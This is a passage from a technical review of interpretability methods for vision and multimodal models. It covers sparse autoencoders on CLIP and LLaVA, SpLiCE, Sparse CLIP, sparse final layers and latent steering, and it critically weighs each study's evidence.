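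The split also affects how researchers name features. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier for blonde hair on CLIP embeddings, then named the latents that contributed most, using the closest word or phrase for each. With the standard SAE, the names included "cactus" and "heron". With the new SAE, they were mostly variations on "blonde", along with "girl" and "woman". The last two point to a known bias in the photographs.

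In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the split between image and text features is real. They trained one SAE on images and another on text, then looked for latents that fire together on matched image-text pairs. An image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42 (a cosine similarity of 0.58). A single latent for both would have to point somewhere in between, and if it pointed exactly halfway, it would lose (1 − 0.58)/2, or 21 per cent, of the squared length of each.

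Some of this distance may come from the SAEs themselves. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starts, and the average similarity between matched directions was only 0.16, though it was 0.92 for the 512 most active latents. Comparing the baseball directions of two SAEs trained on images alone would give a baseline for the distance within one modality.

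Lee and colleagues address this by keeping the two SAEs separate and pairing their latents afterwards, using the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. The table compares this method with a single SAE for both modalities. Retrieval is the share of COCO images whose code is closest to the code of one of their own captions.

| Method | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
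|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Kaushik and colleagues' penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching only renumbers the text latents, so the features are the same in the last two rows, and the zero in the third row doesn't show whether they are meaningful. Even after matching, most images fail to retrieve their own caption. One-to-one pairing may be part of the reason, since Papadimitriou and colleagues found an image latent for surfboards that was linked to a whole cluster of text latents. The evidence supports both explanations of the split, because changing the training makes more latents shared, but forcing them to be shared makes the reconstruction worse.

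### Writing an image as a list of words

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, avoids the naming problem by using a dictionary of words. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after the removal of near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix C. For an image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the non-negative weights w that minimise

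‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁.

This resembles Olshausen and Field's cost function, but with the dictionary fixed in advance. To deal with the modality gap, SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from z and the average word embedding from each column, then rescales the results to length 1. In the example with dogs and cars, subtracting each modality's average would make a photograph and its caption identical. The weights can't be negative because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. "Night" may be the opposite of "day", but "tiger" has no opposite.

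The method usually describes an image with 5 to 20 words. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, the main ones were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For monarch butterflies, they included "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the monarch photographs in the validation set.

SpLiCE's output is readable by construction. Every entry in its dictionary is a word, so it always produces a list of words, whether or not the network uses those concepts. With a small enough λ, it would do so even for an image of static.

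A control experiment by Bhalla and colleagues strengthens the objection. When they replaced the 15,000 word vectors with random ones, the random dictionary often reconstructed CLIP's embeddings about as closely, by cosine similarity, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the words are right. The words did much better than the random vectors on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with the names of the classes. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy was 86 per cent on one collection of objects, compared with 90 per cent for the full embedding, and 66 per cent on a collection of scenes, compared with 67 per cent.

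Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the semantic content of an embedding and drops the rest. This is plausible, but zero-shot classification favours a dictionary of words because it compares images with text embeddings of class names. Adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary significantly raised accuracy on ImageNet. The test shows only that the words preserve what CLIP needs to compare images with words.

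Two further tests don't settle the matter. In a user study with 20 images, people rated SpLiCE's explanations as more informative and more relevant to the image than those of two other methods. But a person can judge only whether "lilac flowers" fits a photograph, not whether CLIP relied on the flowers. In the other test, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97 to 96. This is good evidence that the words carry the right information within the SpLiCE code. But the classifier received only the rebuilt embedding, and the part of the original embedding that SpLiCE failed to reconstruct may also contain information about glasses.

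A list of words also omits which words go together. "Orange", "square", "blue" and "triangle" fit an image of an orange square and a blue triangle and one with the colours swapped equally well. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms that CLIP tends to confuse captions that differ only in such pairings when it compares them with an image. According to the title, this failure is limited to comparisons across modalities. An image embedding may therefore record which colour goes with which shape, even though a list of words cannot.

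The objection is weaker if SpLiCE is only meant to describe images. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classifies it as primarily an interpretation method, and anyone can check the claim about purple flowers by looking at the photographs. A claim about how CLIP reaches an answer would need stronger evidence.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model whose embeddings are sparse from the start, instead of explaining a dense embedding afterwards. They changed a standard design in two ways, widening the final layer 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 entries, and applying ReLU to its output. The model is still trained to match images with captions, and it has no decoder.

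ReLU matters because it removes negative entries. In ordinary CLIP, an image and an unrelated caption can have a low similarity because positive and negative products cancel. Without negative entries, their similarity reaches its minimum of zero only if they share no active entries, while a matching pair can be similar only if it shares some. Unlike a reconstruction loss, the objective therefore rewards features that fire in both modalities and discourages features that fire on everything.

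In small trial runs, ReLU gave better accuracy than an L1 penalty or TopK, both of which made the code sparse from the start of training. Qin and colleagues then trained two large models on 2.2 billion image–text pairs. The sparser model differs only in having a lower cap on the factor that multiplies similarities during training. They found that this cap controls sparsity but don't have a full theoretical explanation for why.

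| | Dense model | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six general image tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Finding the image for a caption (COCO) | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image (COCO) | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that sparsity need not reduce accuracy. This holds for the average of six tests, but the gain comes from one of them, ImageNet-A, where the first sparse model scored 71.9 per cent and the dense one 67.8. Without that test, the dense model would be slightly ahead. Retrieval got worse as the code got sparser. The researchers suspect that the sparse models mainly encode the main subject of an image, while COCO captions often mention several. The wider layer also makes the image encoder 14 per cent larger, and they acknowledge that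 they can't separate the effect of the extra parameters from that of sparsity.

The code is harder to read than it looks from the percentages. On two image collections, the models averaged between 281 and 469 active entries per image. The dense embedding has only 768 numbers, and SpLiCE uses 5 to 20 words.

The sparser model's main gain is in features that fire on both images and text. Most of its features do so by the modality score that Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced, and this was already true after 1 per cent of training. Qin and colleagues could therefore name features by the words that activate them most strongly, and for most features these words fitted the top-activating images well. The fit can be loose, however. A feature they call "British" responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly names of cities.

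A feature's name can also go out of date during training. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Qin and colleagues also say that findings about Sparse CLIP models do not directly transfer to existing dense ones, so we can't use Sparse CLIP to explain what the features of ordinary CLIP mean.

### Inside multimodal language models

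In a model such as LLaVA, image tokens and words pass through the same layers, so an SAE there might find features that respond to both. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on such a model's activations for a shuffled mixture of 1.5 billion image and text tokens, and stresses balancing the two. Otherwise, the more common kind would dominate the reconstruction loss.

There is some evidence that images and text activate the same latents. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* compared the most active 1 per cent of latents in LLaVA 1.5 for images and text of the same ImageNet class, and found overlap for most of the classes it examined. It calls this analysis preliminary and qualitative. Latents that fire on nearly every input would also produce overlap, so the evidence would be stronger alongside a comparison of images from one class with text about another.

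*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) examines how well a dictionary learned from language fits image tokens. It takes SAEs trained on the language model alone and adapts them to the multimodal version, using 50,000 image-question pairs. SAEs adapted only on text tokens had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. Those adapted on image tokens, or on both kinds, moved further from it in the early layers, where image tokens have only just left the projector and their activations differ from those of words. A label given to a latent in the language model may therefore not apply to image tokens in those layers.

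Many image tokens may not describe the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) estimates that about 40 per cent are either attention sinks or "dead" tokens, which stay nearly the same whatever the image shows. A latent that fires on them would be active on images but have no visual meaning.

The modality score is also harder to interpret in a multimodal language model than in CLIP, which encodes images and captions separately. In a multimodal language model, text tokens can take in information from the image through attention. If someone asks what colour a car is, a latent for "red" may fire on the last word of the question because the car in the picture is red. Classifying by token type would count it as a text latent, although the information came from the image. Changing the car's colour while keeping the question the same would show whether the activation came from the image.

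## Do the few active features explain what the model does?

A feature for "red" may fire because the car in a picture is red and still have no effect on the model's answer. To test whether a few active features explain an output, researchers can rebuild the model's last step so that it uses only a few features. They can also change one feature and see whether the output changes.

### Fitting a sparse final layer

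Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, which scores each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the results. In ResNet-50 this layer takes 2,048 features, so for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it has about two million weights, too many for a person to read. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features unchanged and replaced this layer with one whose weights are mostly zero.

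They used the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. To predict a single number y from the features of N images, it finds the weights β that minimise

(1/2N) Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ[α‖β‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂²],

where ŷ is the prediction. (For classes, a classification loss replaces the squared error.) The L1 term can set weights to exactly zero, while the squared term only shrinks them. Solving the problem for a series of values of λ, from large to small, gives a series of layers called the regularisation path.

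Take three uncorrelated features whose correlations with y are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with everything scaled to a variance of 1. Each weight is then the correlation minus αλ, divided by 1 + (1 − α)λ, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.8, the path looks like this:

| λ | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

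From each path, Wong and colleagues picked the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. They report that 20 to 30 features per class are enough for ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent. On a dataset of ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell more, from 83.3 to 77.4 per cent.

They then restricted each ImageNet layer to the ten features with the largest weights, or to all the others.

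| Layer | All features | Top ten | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

Explaining the dense layer by its ten largest weights therefore leaves out a good deal. The sparse layer depends almost entirely on its top ten, partly because it was built to have few others. The dense layer's 55.2 per cent shows that the network holds much of the same information elsewhere, so the sparse layer's top ten features describe that layer better than they describe the original classifier.

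Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. They showed online workers pictures of five features that a layer uses for some class, along with the features' weights, and asked which of three photographs fitted best, without naming the class. Workers picked the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the dense layer. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent.

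The difference is large, but both layers draw on the same pool of features. Five features cover a fair part of what the sparse layer uses for a class and very little of what the dense layer uses, which could explain the difference. The sparse layer may also select clearer features, as Wong and colleagues' examples suggest, but the test can't separate the two explanations.

A sparse layer makes mistakes easier to trace. Setting a single feature to zero removed over 30 per cent of its errors on ImageNet. Workers who saw the misclassified images said the top feature for the wrong class was present in 70.7 per cent of them, compared with 16.6 per cent for a random feature. So people could usually see the feature that led to the error.

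Some of these findings also apply to the original model, which uses a dense layer. Adding a chain-link fence to a photograph could make the model with the sparse layer predict "ballplayer", and such edits sometimes caused errors with the dense layer too. In a toxic-comment classifier, adding the word "christianity" changed the prediction to non-toxic 74.4 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2 per cent with the dense layer.

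### Five features per class

Twenty or thirty features are still a lot to keep in mind. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) aimed for an average of five per class, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven things at once. They added a loss term that rewards features for responding to different parts of an image, fitted a sparse layer, and then retrained the rest of the network to suit it. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent. NABirds, like CUB, is a collection of bird photographs.

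| | CUB | Aircraft | NABirds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, 2,048 features | 86.6 | 91.4 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 76.1 |
| Five per class, before retraining | 84.0 | 90.7 | 81.0 | 92.1 | 62.2 |
| Five per class, after retraining | 86.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| Five per class, only 50 in total | 84.0 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 92.0 | 72.8 |

On the four specialised collections, using five features per class lowered the score by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, and limiting the whole model to 50 features lowered it by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Other networks lost more. For example, Inception-v3 lost 2.0 and 4.0 points respectively on CUB.

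Before retraining (second row), ImageNet accuracy was 14 points below that of the dense layer, so five of the original features per class do not account for the original classifier. Retraining closed the gap by changing the features. The five new features belong to a network designed to be interpretable, so reading them is useful if that network is the one in use, but does not help explain an existing network.

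Later versions keep the idea but change how features are assigned. *QPM* (2025) solves one optimisation problem to select features and assign them to classes, with weights of only 0 or 1. It also gives every class the same number of features. When that number is only an average, some classes get fewer features, and those features become less general and so harder to interpret. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts this kind of layer to a visual foundation model.

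### What a short list can hide

If 1,000 classes use five features each from a pool of 50, an average feature serves 100 classes. A broad concept such as fur might apply to that many, but a feature can also serve 100 classes by responding to several unrelated things. In a large pool, features can instead be too narrow. When the *Take 5* models could use all 2,048 features, many features served only one class. Saying that a bird is a blue jay because the blue-jay feature is active explains little. In a 50-feature model for CUB, some features matched labelled attributes such as a colour or a needle-shaped bill, and others matched none.

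In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found polysemantic features in QPM models of every architecture they tested. One of their tests used images of birds and cars, where it is hard to argue that a feature shared by both stands for one concept. To split a feature, they recorded which ReLUs in the network were on for each image that activates it, then grouped the images by these patterns. This separated every feature shared by birds and cars into bird concepts and car concepts with no errors.

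Splitting also made the models' predictions more precise. The researchers used conformal prediction, in which a model lists enough classes to include the right one a chosen percentage of the time. With that set to 88 per cent on ImageNet, the lists shrank to 66 per cent of their former length. A feature that responds to both gulls and headlights raises the score for gulls on pictures of cars, and splitting it removes that interference. The split features also use extra information from inside the network, which alone could shorten the lists. Neither result measures whether people understand the new concepts.

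A feature with a correct name can also mislead through concept leakage. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have labelled, such as "red wing", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Suppose two species both have red wings, but the model gives "red wing" a score of 0.80 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The final layer can separate them with a cut-off of 0.875, even though the concept is equally true of both. The explanation will list "red wing" as the reason for a decision that was based on information unrelated to the name.

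*Take 5* cites two earlier studies which suggest that training both stages together leads the model to store such extra information. Its own results on CUB are consistent with this, as a bottleneck model with 112 concepts reached 80.1 per cent when the stages were trained together and 76.0 per cent when they were trained separately. Leakage is only one possible reason for the gap. Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 would test for leakage more directly, because it removes the differences that can carry extra information.

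### Changing one latent

A sparse final layer also leaves open where its features came from. To test features deeper in a network, Stevens and colleagues change one latent in an SAE's code, as described earlier, and run the rest of the model on the decoded result. Because the decoder is linear and they add back the reconstruction error, an activation x simply becomes

x′ = x + (f′ₖ − fₖ)wₖ,

where fₖ and f′ₖ are the latent's old and new values and wₖ is its direction in the dictionary. Changing a latent thus amounts to pushing the activation along one direction.

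When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a latent for blue feathers in CLIP's features, a classifier using those features changed its label for a photograph from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" latent in DINOv2, a program that labels image regions relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", while other regions hardly changed. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce such specific and sensible changes. But the researchers found the latents by hand and present examples instead of success rates, so we don't know how often a latent with a clear name behaves this way.

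A small study suggests that the few active features may often not explain what the model does. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose eight latents with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. Setting the latent to zero everywhere in the image never changed the predicted aircraft. Blurring the area around the patch changed it in 22.0 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a random area. The latents therefore pointed to parts of the image that affected the prediction, but the classifier did not depend on any single latent. Blurring an area also removes whatever other latents respond to there. As with the ablation of class-selective units, a null result for one latent can also mean that others carry the same information.

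### Steering LLaVA

Pach and colleagues placed an SAE after LLaVA's image encoder and set one latent to a chosen value in every image token. This let them introduce concepts that were not in the image. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. At first it wrote one, but as they raised a "pencil" latent, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. When they used negative values, LLaVA stopped mentioning knives or a laptop that were clearly visible in the image.

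To measure the effect, they set one latent at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what the image shows in one word. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 images that most activate the latent.

| | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Random class name and image | 0.185 |
| White image, no steering | 0.212 |
| White image, steering | 0.259 |
| Correct class name and image | 0.283 |

The white-image figures are averages over 1,000 latents. In a test with photographs and ten latents, steering raised the similarity from 0.211 to 0.263. Pach and colleagues describe the gain as about 22 per cent of the range between the two bounds, but 22 per cent is the increase over the unsteered value. The gain is about 48 per cent of the range (0.047 out of 0.098).

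The effect is therefore larger than the paper claims. It can't come from LLaVA naming just any object, because random names score only 0.185. However, the 1,000 latents were the first in a Matryoshka SAE, where general features tend to end up, so the average may differ for more specific features.

It may take more than one latent to represent a whole class. *Line of Sight* took directions that steer a multimodal language model towards an ImageNet class and rebuilt them from SAE latents. With as few as 20 latents, the rebuilt directions steered the model about as well as the originals.

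### Values the model never produces

Pach and colleagues set latents to 100, but their main text doesn't give the latents' usual range. That range affects what the result means. Suppose that a latent f varies between 0 and 5 on real images, and that later layers respond to its direction only above 10, so that the output is max(0, f − 10). Setting f to 100 would raise the output from 0 to 90, so steering would work even though the model never uses the latent on real images, where the output is always 0.

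A large increase in one latent can also act through another. Suppose the model does use a second latent, which also varies between 0 and 5, and the two latents' directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1. Raising the first latent from 3 to 100 moves the activation by 97 along its own direction and by 9.7 along the second. The 9.7 is almost twice the second latent's normal maximum and could account for the whole effect.

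Setting a latent to zero is usually a milder change, because a sparse latent is zero on most images anyway. Negative values, like those that removed the knives, are again outside the range the SAE's encoder can produce. If pushing activations along a direction changes the output, later layers can respond to that direction. To show that the model normally relies on it, a researcher needs to make changes within the natural range on ordinary images and find that they affect the output more than equal changes along other directions. Edited pairs of images can add to this evidence, since they change the picture without intervening in the network.

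### Turning the change into a picture

A change of label from one bird to another doesn't show which visual property a latent represents. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) use a decoder to turn the altered patch tokens back into an image. The top images for one latent showed pale tail feathers, but the latent could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Raising the latent turned the tail white in the decoded images.

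To test whether such pictures help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, different kinds of evidence about a latent and asked which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
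| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Top and bottom images and interventions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Across four image collections and two networks, supplementing the top images with images that barely activate the latent helped by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding interventions to both sets helped further in seven of eight cases, by at most 1.8 points. Most of the benefit of a contrast is therefore available without any intervention. The test covered only very sparse latents, because it left out those that fire on more than 0.1 per cent of images.

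The decoded pictures are not fully reliable either. Gu and colleagues passed them back through the network to check whether the latent had changed as intended. It had in 64.4 per cent of cases for latents on patch tokens and 87.0 per cent for latents on the CLS token, which they changed indirectly through groups of patch latents. When a picture fails this check, it may reflect errors in the SAE or the decoder more than the meaning of the latent.

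In the same experiments, Gu and colleagues pushed the patch tokens along the gradient, the direction that raises a CLS latent fastest. The images collapsed once the push exceeded 1 per cent of the tokens' overall size. When they used a direction built from a limited set of patch latents instead, the response kept rising until the push reached about 20 per cent.

### Neurons that matter for few images

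Another approach measures what a unit contributes while the model runs normally. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) does this for neurons in CLIP's image encoder. These neurons contribute negligibly to the output directly. Ablation understates their role because many neurons encode the same thing and later layers compensate when one is removed.

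Gandelsman and colleagues therefore follow a neuron's activity through the later attention heads to the output. They multiply its activation on each token by the attention that the CLS token pays to that token, apply the head's fixed matrices, and add up the results over tokens, heads and layers. Replacing these contributions with their averages for all neurons in one layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 per cent. Replacing the activations themselves and letting the later layers adjust reduced it only to 52.3 per cent. The first figure reflects what the neurons normally contribute, whereas the second also includes how well the later layers compensate for their loss.

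By this measure, each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images, and that effect can be approximated by a single direction in CLIP's shared space. In the layer just described, one direction per neuron explains only about 48 per cent of the variance, but replacing the effects with this approximation hardly lowers accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues rebuilt each direction from a small set of text descriptions, much as SpLiCE does for images, and found that, despite its sparse effects, a neuron typically corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated. The descriptions for one neuron included a stretch limousine, a pinstripe suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

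These mixtures affect CLIP's answers. The researchers found concepts that share neurons with a wrong class and generated images containing them. CLIP misclassified these images at a significant rate. The added objects could also mislead CLIP in other ways, but the test doesn't edit its activations, so it is better evidence of how CLIP normally uses its neurons than steering with an extreme value.
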